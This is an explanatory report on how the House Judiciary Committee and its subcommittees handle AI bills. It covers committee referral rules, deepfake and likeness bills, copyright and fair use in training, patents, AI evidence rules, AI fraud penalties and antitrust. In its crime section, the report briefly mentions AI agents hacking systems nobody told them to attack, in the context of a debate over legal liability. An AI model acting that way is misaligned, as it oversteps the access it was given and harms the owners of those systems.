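# The House Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction over AI: copyright, courts, crime and civil liability

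## How to tell which House committee gets an AI bill

The House Judiciary Committee is a standing committee, a permanent panel that studies bills on its assigned subjects before the full House votes on them. It dates from 1813 and handles the federal courts, criminal law, civil liberties, antitrust, patents and copyright. A good part of Congress's work on artificial intelligence falls under these subjects, and much of the rest belongs to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which House rules allow it to consider bills, so it determines which members can rewrite an AI bill or block it by not acting on it.

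A chair from the majority party runs each committee. The ranking member, who is the senior member from the minority party, has much less power. Under the House Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025), for example, the chair must show the ranking member a draft subpoena at least a day before issuing it, but does not need the ranking member's consent. Subcommittees are smaller groups of the committee's members, each covering some of its subjects. They hold hearings and can vote on bills, but they report only to the full committee. A markup is a meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. A bill is "reported" when the full committee approves it and sends it to the House. In the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), Judiciary's chair is Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, and its ranking member is Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat. Democrats won the House in November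 2026, so a Democrat will chair the committee from January 2027.

### What Rule X covers

Rule X is the House rule that lists each standing committee's subjects. The current text, with the Parliamentarian's notes on precedent, is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives*. Judiciary has nineteen entries. Many of them (presidential succession, state boundary lines, mutiny) will never meet an AI bill. These six do:

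- "The judiciary and judicial proceedings, civil and criminal." This reaches bills on who may sue over a harm involving AI, and how the case runs.
- Federal courts and judges, which would take in a bill on judges' own use of AI.
- Civil liberties, such as limits on government use of face recognition.
- "Criminal law enforcement and criminalization." The House added the first half of this entry in 2005 and the last word in 2015. A new federal crime of AI-assisted fraud would fit here.
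- Patents, the Patent and Trademark Office, copyrights and trademarks. Disputes over training AI models on copyrighted books belong under this entry.
- "Protection of trade and commerce against unlawful restraints and monopolies," which is antitrust.

AI is not on the list, nor is it among the fifteen entries for Energy and Commerce or the fourteen for Science, mostly because the lists are old. Congress codified most of Rule X in 1946 from even older precedents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014), a paper by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, and the House has revised it only occasionally since. A committee that wants an AI bill therefore has to claim it through a subject already on its list.

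Energy and Commerce has the broadest jurisdiction of the three. Its entries include "interstate and foreign commerce generally," consumer affairs and consumer protection, and the regulation of interstate and foreign communications. Nearly every AI product crosses state lines, so the commerce entry is a natural basis for general AI regulation, including a bill to override state AI laws (preemption). The consumer protection entry covers bills that rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It also covers vehicle safety, most likely including the safety of self-driving vehicles. Entries on health and electric power cover medical AI and the electricity supply of data centers.

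The Science Committee has a narrower claim, based on its jurisdiction over the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation, and "scientific research, development, and demonstration." A bill that directs the institute to write tests for AI models, or the foundation to pay for research computing, falls well within that jurisdiction. But none of the committee's assigned subjects covers consumer protection or criminal law, so another committee probably has a claim on a research bill with an enforcement section.

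### How the House refers a bill

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. In practice, the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the day-to-day referral decisions as the Speaker's agent. When a bill's wording is ambiguous or contested, the Parliamentarian will hear oral or written arguments from interested members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (March 2020).

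The test applies to each provision separately. House Rule XII directs the Speaker to ensure, as far as feasible, that every committee with jurisdiction over a provision can consider it. What the provisions do therefore matters much more than the bill's topic or title. For example, a bill about AI companions for children would likely go to Judiciary if its operative sentences create a federal crime, and to Energy and Commerce if they order the FTC to write a rule. If they only fund a study of the companions' effects, Science has a good claim.

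The statute that the bill amends matters almost as much. Once a bill becomes law, the House presumes that later amendments to that law belong to the committee where the bill originated. Committees therefore gain jurisdiction that can't be inferred from the text of Rule X. A sponsor who prefers a particular committee can also influence the referral when drafting the bill, by choosing which Act to amend.

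Many bills are referred to several committees because their provisions fall under different jurisdictions. The Speaker names a primary committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. House rules have required this since 1995 and have allowed an exception for extraordinary circumstances since 2003. The Congressional Research Service found only three uses of the exception by 2020, all on the Medicare prescription drug benefit. Other committees receive an additional referral when the bill is introduced. Each gets the whole bill but may act only on the provisions within its jurisdiction, and a member can raise a point of order against changes outside that jurisdiction.

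A sequential referral comes after another committee has reported the bill. This can happen when a markup has added language on a subject in a different committee's jurisdiction. The referral always has a deadline, and the Speaker may limit it to the relevant parts of the bill. The rules also allow the Speaker to divide a bill and send each part to a different committee, but such split referrals are rare.

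Predicting a bill's fate requires knowing which committee is primary. The Speaker rarely sets a deadline for the primary committee, and the House generally defers to its decision on whether to report the bill, so that committee can usually stop the bill by not acting. Once it reports the bill, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the additional committees, and any that miss it automatically lose the bill. Until then, they can delay the bill and revise their own parts of it.

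The first page of the printed bill shows which committee is primary and which are additional. The *Define to Defeat Act of 2025*, a House bill unrelated to AI, has the standard wording. The House referred it to Judiciary, "and in addition to" the committees on Oversight and Government Reform and on Education and Workforce, "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker." The committee named before "in addition to" is the primary one. If the line names only one committee, the House referred the bill to that committee alone.

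Informal factors also influence referral. Committees sometimes sign memoranda about the boundaries between their jurisdictions, but these cannot override Rule X. The Speaker and the Parliamentarian may consider the sponsor's expertise and committee seat, especially if the sponsor is a chair or ranking member. According to the Congressional Research Service, timing can also matter, because when a bill follows a member's hearings on its subject, there may be an implicit understanding that it should go to that member's committee. If the House sends a bill to the wrong committee and nobody corrects the error, that committee gains jurisdiction over the bill, and the referral becomes a precedent for similar ones. AI has few settled precedents, so early referrals may carry more weight than they would in an area like bankruptcy law.

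### Two deepfake bills, two committees

The House sent two similar bills from 2025 to different committees. Both deal with people who use AI to make a realistic sexual image of a real person and spread it without consent.

Representative María Elvira Salazar introduced the Take It Down Act as H.R. 633 on January 22, 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 633* (2025) shows that the bill was referred only to Energy and Commerce, even though it creates a federal crime and "criminalization" is on Judiciary's list.

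The referral line gives no reasons, but the text suggests two. First, according to the section-by-section analysis in *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, the new offense goes in section 223 of the Communications Act of 1934, which already punished obscene and harassing phone calls. The drafters could have put it in title 18 of the United States Code, the main body of federal criminal law. Second, the other half of the bill is consumer regulation. Online platforms must take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and a platform that fails to comply answers to the FTC. There is also an old precedent, since the U.S. House of Representatives includes bills to prevent "the carriage of indecent and harmful pictures or literature" among the subjects that Energy and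 Commerce has handled.

One of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on online harms on March 26, and the full committee reported the bill 49 to 1 on April 8. The majority refused all amendments because it wanted to adopt the exact text the Senate had passed. Congress cleared the Senate version on April 28, and the President signed it on May 19.

The DEFIANCE Act would address the same problem in another way, by giving the person in the image a private right of action (a statutory right to sue). According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of members' positions, the Senate text would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image, or who asked for it and received it. They could recover $150,000, or $250,000 where the image is tied to assault, stalking or harassment. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on May 21,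 2025, two days after the Take It Down Act became law. The House referred it only to the Judiciary Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 3562* (2025).

The underlying statute helps to explain the result here too. Digital Policy Alert's *Senate passed Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-consensual Edits Act of 2025* identifies it as section 1309 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2022. Congress passed that section as part of a wider renewal of the Violence Against Women Act, and it lets people sue over the release of real intimate images. Whether the 2022 right also covers deepfakes is unsettled, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the new criminal law did not amend it.

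What the amended section does is a better guide to which committee gets a bill than the section's title number in the United States Code. Section 1309 was part of a large spending law and is in title 15, "Commerce and Trade," but the House sent the bill amending it to neither Appropriations nor Energy and Commerce. The section deals with lawsuits between two people in federal court, which are judicial proceedings.

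A bill that gave victims a right to sue and set an FTC takedown rule for platforms would presumably go to both committees, and the dispute would be over which one was primary.

A bill can also stall without being referred to a committee, as the Senate version of the DEFIANCE Act did in the House. The Senate passed that version, S. 1837, by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026. The House received it the same day and "held [it] at the desk," according to the action list in The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which means that the Speaker has not referred it to any committee. Judiciary has the House version, H.R. 3562, but House leaders could bring the Senate bill to a vote without a Judiciary markup. They had not done so by December 2, 2026. Both versions expire with the 119th Congress in January 2027.

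### Which Judiciary subcommittee takes it

House rules leave each committee to assign subjects to its own subcommittees, and Judiciary did so in the rules it adopted on January 15, 2025. The table leaves out subjects that are unlikely to bear on AI.

| Subcommittee | Subjects that could reach an AI bill |
|---|---|
| Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet | Copyright, patents, trademarks, trade secrets; court administration, evidence and civil procedure; information technology; "emerging technologies" |
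| Constitution and Limited Government | Constitutional and civil rights; civil liberties; tort and product liability; the effect of AI regulation on these |
| Crime and Federal Government Surveillance | Federal Criminal Code; sentencing; criminal procedure; law enforcement |
| Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust | Antitrust and competition policy; administrative law; interstate compacts; the effect of AI regulation on these |
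| Immigration Integrity, Security, and Enforcement | Immigration and border security, where a bill concerns AI used for either |
| Oversight | How agencies within the committee's jurisdiction carry out the law |

The Courts subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name but not in its list of subjects. The list does include "emerging technologies", which surely covers AI, so the omission does little to narrow the subcommittee's jurisdiction. Similarly, the Crime subcommittee has "Surveillance" in its name but not in its list. The two subcommittees whose lists do mention AI are Constitution and Antitrust, which cover "the effect of the regulation of artificial intelligence" on their other subjects.

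Read literally, that phrase covers the regulation of AI, not the technology itself. Under this clause, the Constitution subcommittee handles complaints that an AI licensing law would restrict speech, and the Antitrust subcommittee handles complaints that it would shield the largest companies from competitors. Complaints that an AI system itself discriminates already belong to the Constitution subcommittee because its list includes civil rights. The list also includes tort liability, so on paper a bill to make AI companies pay for injuries their products cause belongs to that subcommittee, not the one with AI in its name.

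In the 118th Congress (2023 to January 2025), the Courts subcommittee was called "Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet," and Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Judiciary* still uses that name. The committee added AI to the title in 2025. The list of subjects has grown over a longer period. An archived committee page from the 113th Congress (2013 to 2015), *Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet*, lists copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology but not trade secrets or emerging technologies. The two clauses on AI regulation were probably also added in 2025, because they are missing from the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Subcommittees* page, which pairs the new subcommittee names with what looks like older wording. The adopted rules are the most reliable text, since the majority's own web page for the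 Courts subcommittee also leaves out "emerging technologies."

These rules leave the chair considerable discretion. The full committee keeps "such matters as determined by the Chair," and the chair can also send any subcommittee matters that aren't on its list. An AI bill may skip the subcommittees and go straight to a full committee markup.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat a hearing as proof of jurisdiction. Committees have more latitude to investigate than to report bills, and the Congressional Research Service expects overlaps to be wider and more frequent in investigations than in legislation. Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, and Science can all question the same AI executive in the same month, but only the referral line on a bill shows which of them may amend it.

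A bill that creates a right to sue does not always go to Judiciary, though the two deepfake bills might suggest it does. The notes to Rule X record that in 1962 the predecessor of Energy and Commerce had jurisdiction over bills creating civil remedies for false advertising. An AI bill that sets rules for what companies may tell consumers, and lets consumers sue over violations, could well follow that precedent and go to Energy and Commerce, with Judiciary receiving an additional referral or none.

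Committees must adopt new rules in the first months of each Congress, and a Democratic majority will write Judiciary's in early 2027. It may rename the subcommittees, change the subjects they cover or drop the AI clauses. Rule X is likely to change less. The last change to Judiciary's list recorded in the House's own notes added the word "criminalization," and party control of the House has changed twice since then.

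## Copyright, patents and the federal courts

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, and Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, have led the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and AI through both Congresses, Issa as chair and Johnson as ranking member. They held a hearing on state AI laws, *AI at a Crossroads*, in September 2025, but most of their AI work concerns intellectual property. That work began with three hearings between May 2023 and April 2024 on three separate questions: whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without permission, whether people need a federal right in their own voice and face, and whether anyone can own what an AI system produces. Bills usually address only one of these questions.

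Johnson took a clearer position on training than Issa did. At the opening hearing, on May 17, 2023, Johnson doubted that a commercial system built almost entirely on other people's work "owes nothing, not even notice, to the owners of the works it uses." According to the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), Issa expected Congress to "find middle ground that respects existing copyright law," and he accepted that generative AI needs far more data than exists outside copyright. He thought Congress could fairly easily require developers to keep a searchable index where artists could check for their work. He was less sure about payment, and asked how anyone would divide the money among a billion works.

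### Training on copyrighted work

Copyright owners control the copying of their works, and training a model involves making copies. AI developers therefore rely on fair use, a defense in section 107 of the Copyright Act that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it transforms the original), the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. Most of the dispute over AI is about purpose and market effect.

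Two of the five witnesses in May 2023 thought training would generally be fair use. Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argued that courts could deal with any model that exceeded fair use. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said models learn facts, language and visual concepts from copyrighted data, which developers then set aside. He conceded that a model's output can still infringe copyright.

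The other three witnesses were working artists. Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer, had the best legal argument. He said stock photo agencies already sell licenses for AI training, so unlicensed copying takes sales away from photographers. This argument concerns the market factor, but its weakness is that a lost fee counts as harm only if the developer owed it. Two federal judges in California rejected the argument in June 2025.

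The creators who testified disagreed about licensing, so they had no single licensing bill to ask for. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, thought the music industry's collecting societies could be a model, because registered songs, recordings and composers already have identifying numbers. Dan Navarro, a songwriter who agreed with Irwin on almost everything else, opposed compulsory licenses and wanted free negotiation. Damle had warned in his opening statement that training takes billions of works, many times more than any American licensing scheme has covered.

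The courts have since moved faster than Congress. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of the June 2025 rulings, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Jamie Raskin, the full committee's ranking member, told a subcommittee hearing on June 30, 2026 that the datasets included books he had written, according to *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators*, by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. ARL's *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act* notes that Representative Deborah Ross incorrectly said at an April 2026 hearing that Anthropic had lost a lawsuit over training.

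Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, told senators in May 2026 that fair use law seemed to be working for AI training. She saw no need to amend section 107, the fair use provision, unless that changed, according to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*, an account from the library community. Her position makes a House bill to settle the fair use question unlikely for now. Bills on disclosure are more practical, because artists can't sue over copying they don't know about.

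The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records to find out whether it used their work. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the subpoena would cover only works the requester owns or controls, and that noncommercial end users would be exempt. The bill would amend copyright law, so it falls within the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction. Senators reintroduced it in July 2025, and the first House version followed. In June 2026, Johnson was still asking witnesses whether Congress should require this kind of transparency. The bill expires in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

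The CLEAR Act would instead make developers act first, by telling the Register which copyrighted works they used. AIP's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill was introduced in the Senate on February 10, 2026. Its lead sponsor, Adam Schiff, had introduced a very similar bill, H.R. 7913, in April 2024, when he was a House member on Issa's subcommittee. The House referred it to Judiciary, where it expired.

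Not all disclosure bills go to Judiciary. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 also covered training data, but it directed the FTC to write the standards, and the House referred it to Energy and Commerce.

### Ownership of AI output

American copyright requires a human author. Participants at the hearing on April 10, 2024 disagreed about how much the human has to do, but nobody seriously disputed the requirement itself. Since 2023 the Copyright Office has told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to exclude it from their claim.

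Kristelia Garcia, a law professor at Georgetown, defended this approach by describing two ways she could use ChatGPT to write her testimony. If she only told it to write congressional testimony, she would have contributed an idea, which copyright does not protect. She argued that she should get a copyright if she gave it her arguments, revised the result repeatedly and then put a few of its sentences into her own draft. She thought courts could handle the cases in between and Congress did not need to legislate.

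Sandra Aistars of George Mason University objected that artists can't take a finished work apart element by element to prove what they controlled. She would ask whether the artist was carrying out their own creative vision. She also argued that refusing protection would help AI companies, because they could train on the unprotected works for free.

Issa leaned toward Aistars's position. The House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), the transcript of this third hearing, records him promising that the committee would be "forward leaning" on protection for works that people create with AI. He also sounded unenthusiastic about leaving the details to litigation.

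Decisions by the Copyright Office and the courts have mostly favored Garcia's position. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as an author, and that existing law was adequate. That March, a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

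### A federal right in voice and likeness

Copyright protects a singer's recording but not the sound of her voice. Many states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people sue over commercial use of their identity, but no general federal equivalent exists. Issa and Johnson discussed this gap at a hearing in Los Angeles on February 2, 2024, which the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024) records as Part II. Issa opened with a video of an imitation Johnny Cash and wanted the singer's estate to receive proper compensation for such uses. Johnson said the question was "not if, but how, Congress should act to protect artists."

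The country singer Lainey Wilson testified as a victim of AI imitation. Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, endorsed the No AI FRAUD Act, which Representatives María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean had introduced on January 10. MeriTalk describes the bill as creating an intellectual property right over one's voice and likeness. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, was also on the panel. She has long warned that people who can sell the rights to their identity can also lose control of it, for example to a record label. The House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it expired when the 118th Congress ended.

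Issa preferred a narrower bill, the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA), which he introduced in December 2024. *Constitution and Judiciary*, from his office, presents it as a protection against unauthorized commercial use of a person's voice, image or likeness. PADRA also expired within weeks.

PADRA and the NO FAKES Act, the successor to Salazar and Dean's bill, use different kinds of law to address digital replicas, computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. PADRA would have amended the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Trademark law aims to stop sellers from misleading buyers about who made or endorsed a product, so a claim generally depends on buyer confusion. NO FAKES would make a person's voice and likeness property. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a federal right that every individual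 would hold and could license to others.

If someone sold a song in a copy of Wilson's voice, clearly labeled as an AI imitation she had no part in, the label could well defeat a trademark claim, since few buyers would be confused. It shouldn't help the seller under NO FAKES, because the violation is using the replica without her permission.

NO FAKES would also make a platform liable for hosting a replica that it knew to be unauthorized, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a summary from the office of Marsha Blackburn, the bill's lead Senate sponsor. The bill excludes some replicas on First Amendment grounds and would override future state laws on replicas. It calls the right "intellectual property," which matters because the federal law that shields websites from most suits over users' posts makes an exception for intellectual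 property claims.

In *Tell Congress* (2026), Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill, arguing that it would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. The sponsors tried to address such concerns in 2026 by adding a procedure for challenging wrongful takedowns. Chris Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, supports a federal right but told the subcommittee in June that this procedure was too rigid. He also complained that the bill would replace state law only for expressive works and so would not create a national standard, according to IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026).

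On May 20, 2026, the House referred its bill, H.R. 8915, only to the Judiciary Committee, even though the bill would regulate online platforms (Congress Docket, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved its version in June (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on September 30, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on his own (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

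### Why the Copyright Office has two overseers

The Judiciary Committee writes copyright law, and the Copyright Office administers it. The Register of Copyrights has a statutory duty to advise Congress on copyright, as Perlmutter (2026) noted in written testimony. But the Office is part of the Library of Congress, which the House Administration Committee oversees. Congress put copyright registration in the Library in 1870, partly to build its collection, since copyright owners have to deposit copies of their works. About a quarter of the Library's collections still come from these deposits.

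This division mattered little for AI until May 2025. On May 9 the Office released an advance version of its report on AI training, which concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. In the Office's view, developers go beyond fair use when they make commercial use of huge numbers of copyrighted works to produce material that competes with them, especially if they got the works illegally. The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop before Congress intervened.

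The White House dismissed Perlmutter the next day. It had fired her superior, Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, on May 8. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on House Administration, linked Perlmutter's dismissal to the report. The timing is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it.

Perlmutter sued, arguing that the President had no power to remove her because a statute gives the Librarian the power to appoint the Register. The White House answered that the power to remove goes with the power to appoint, according to a news article that Currier (2025) reposted. An appeals court let her return to work in September 2025 while the case continued, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court put off a decision on the administration's request to lift that order. She appeared before a Senate subcommittee as Register on May 12, 2026 (Donaldson, 2026).

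A House bill would shift much of this control toward Judiciary. Representative Morgan Griffith introduced H.R. 6028 in November 2025 to end the Library's supervision of the Office. The President would appoint the Register for ten years, with Senate confirmation, from three candidates recommended jointly by the leaders of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress*. Library groups object, and the Library Copyright Alliance warned in December 2025 that fast-tracking the bill could threaten the deposit system, according to its list of filings, *Pro Codes Testimony* (2026).

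### Patents

A patent also needs a human inventor, and the April 2024 hearing covered this requirement too. The Patent and Trademark Office had just issued guidance on how much a person must contribute to an invention made with AI. Claire Laporte of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, called the result nonsensical, because the same invention might be patentable if a scientist used older methods but not if she used AI.

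Joshua Landau, of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, was more worried about too many patents. He said foreign applicants could overwhelm the patent office with AI-generated inventions. He also pointed out that an invention can't be patented if it would be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If Albert Einstein, Landau and Landau's six-year-old son could all get the same answer from an AI tool, arguably none of them has invented anything. AI may therefore make patents harder to get even when there is a human inventor.

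The patent office withdrew the 2024 guidance in November 2025 and replaced it with a version that treats AI as a tool, much as Laporte wanted. When Director John Squires testified on March 26, 2026, Darrell Issa praised the agency's AI guidelines and its use of AI to examine applications. He disagreed with Squires about the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where a company facing a patent suit can challenge the patent before specialist judges. *Issa notes Trump USPTO achievements, urges utilization of PTAB* (2026), published by Issa's office, quotes him urging Squires not to let the board be "ignored or cast aside." The board is faster and cheaper than a trial, which matters to AI developers because they are as exposed to patent suits as other software companies.

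### Evidence rules for the federal courts

Congress lets the federal courts draft their own rules of evidence but keeps the power to overrule them. An advisory committee of judges and lawyers writes a proposal and takes public comments. The proposal then needs approval from a second committee, from the Judicial Conference (the courts' policymaking body) and from the Supreme Court, which must send it to Congress by May 1. It takes effect on December 1 unless Congress passes a law to stop, delay or change it. However, a rule on privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, has no force until Congress approves it.

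Congress used this power in 1973, when it blocked the original Federal Rules of Evidence, and it passed its own version two years later. Judiciary would handle a similar bill on AI evidence, most likely through Issa and Johnson's subcommittee.

Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony. Under Rule 702, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, properly applied to the case. A party that offers a machine's output without an expert may avoid that test now. Under the proposal, someone who used an AI model to estimate a car's speed from a video would have to show the judge that the model was reliable for that purpose. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

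Some critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The Justice Department's representative cast the advisory committee's only vote against publishing it. The rule does not cover deepfakes, for which the committee drafted separate language but held it back.

The courts published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 16, 2026. Publication did not commit the judges to adopting it. The rule could take effect on December 1, 2027 at the earliest, so any review would fall to the next Congress.

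### What Issa's retirement leaves open

Issa announced in March 2026 that he would not run again, after California redrew his district to favor Democrats (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Darrell Issa of California says he will retire*). He then tried to get his main bills passed. "NO FAKES is going to move under my watch," he said at the June 30 hearing. *Issa commits to US Judiciary votes on deepfake, anti-piracy legislation* (Robertson, 2026) reports that he wanted full committee votes on deepfakes and piracy before the end of the term. In September he introduced H.R. 10364, a bill against foreign piracy sites. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027.

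Issa would have lost the chair after the election even if he had not retired. His retirement matters more among House Republicans, few of whom are likely to make intellectual property a priority, according to *Without Issa, IP reform interests left rudderless in US House* (Robertson, 2026). The patent board may lose its most committed defender in the House, and a new NO FAKES bill would need another senior Republican to win over colleagues who share Cruz's objections.

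Johnson was still the subcommittee's ranking member on December 1, 2026, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Press Releases*. That position gives him a strong claim to the chair once Democrats take over. His record suggests he would push harder than Issa on training disclosure, and perhaps on payment.

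## Crime, competition and civil liability

Three other subcommittees handle most of the House Judiciary Committee's AI questions that don't involve intellectual property or court procedure. These subcommittees cover crime, antitrust and tort law, the rules for who pays when one person harms another.

### Crime

Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, chairs the Subcommittee on Crime and Federal Government Surveillance, and Lucy McBath, a Georgia Democrat, is its ranking member, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Subcommittee Assignments*. An AI bill belongs in this subcommittee if it changes what federal law punishes, how severely it punishes, or how police may investigate.

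The Take It Down Act made sharing sexual deepfakes a federal crime. There is less need for new fraud offenses, because the wire fraud statute applies whatever software the offender uses. It already covers someone who clones a man's voice and phones his grandmother for bail money.

Other bills leave the crime unchanged but raise the punishment for committing it with AI. Prosecutors must then also prove the use of AI, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that a jury must find almost any fact that raises the maximum sentence. If such a bill defines AI too broadly, it could double the fine for someone who committed fraud and used a chatbot only to correct spelling.

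Ted Lieu, a California Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. The bill would double the top fine for bank fraud to $2 million when the offender used AI, and it also covers mail fraud, wire fraud and the impersonation of federal officials. Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison and bank fraud up to 30, so there is less room to increase prison terms. The House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it expires in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

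A rule on police use of AI restricts the government without punishing anyone. Lieu has also proposed a bill that would require a warrant for many police searches using face recognition. Such a bill concerns both criminal procedure, which is on the Crime subcommittee's list, and civil liberties, which are on the Constitution subcommittee's list. The committee's chair would decide which subcommittee gets it.

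The Crime subcommittee's July 16, 2025 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation*, was mainly about offenders. It covered fraud, identity theft and child exploitation, and what police need to investigate them. One witness was Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators. TRM had counted a 456 percent rise in reports of scams using generative AI over the year to April 2025. People submit those reports themselves, so some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognizing AI. The panel also included Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, which has long opposed police use of face recognition.

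Congress has less freedom to write new offenses on child abuse imagery than on fraud. Federal law already covers computer-made images that look just like a real child, and obscene images even when no child exists. But in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a broader ban on images made without real children violated the First Amendment. Some bills therefore target the companies that host the material. The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue them, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2025, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

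Bills against AI fraud don't always go to Judiciary. The QUIET Act would double the maximum penalties for robocalls that use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. It would amend the Communications Act, and the House referred it to Energy and Commerce. The SCAM Act, H.R. 7548, would forbid online platforms to run fraudulent paid advertisements if they hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep such ads out. The law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed the bill as "introduced" in August. Because the bill would regulate what platforms may show, it fits more naturally under Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction.

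AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, and longer prison sentences can't fix that problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that existing law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning and describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators responsible for hacking by their agents. A House version that amended the hacking law would fall under the Crime subcommittee, because that law is part of the main federal criminal code.

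### Competition

Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, chairs the Subcommittee on the Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust. Its ranking member is Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat. An AI question falls under antitrust law if it concerns a merger, an agreement between competitors, or a dominant company's efforts to keep rivals out.

A bill on pricing software could fall under antitrust, which belongs to Judiciary, or consumer protection, which belongs to Energy and Commerce. If rival landlords feed their private data into one program and all follow its recommended rents, they may be fixing prices. The Justice Department sued the software company RealPage on roughly that theory in 2024. If a single store uses AI to guess which customers are desperate and charge them more, there is no agreement and probably no monopoly, so a bill on that practice would be consumer protection.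 The FTC enforces both kinds of law, so a mention of the FTC in a bill doesn't indicate which committee will get it.

The subcommittee held its hearing on AI innovation and competition on April 2, 2025. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute testified, according to POPVOX's record of the event, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members also sent written questions to Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and to Alvaro Bedoya, whom President Trump had dismissed from the FTC two weeks earlier. Coniglio, Melugin and Chilson all work for groups that are generally wary of new technology regulation, so the panel leaned toward the majority's view.

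The case against the incumbents is that they control scarce inputs. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Few developers can afford to own enough of them, so most rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell their own AI models. A startup may therefore depend on its competitors for what it needs most. Google and Meta also hold data from billions of users that a newcomer can't buy. In January 2025, after studying the cloud companies' deals with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers to switch providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them.

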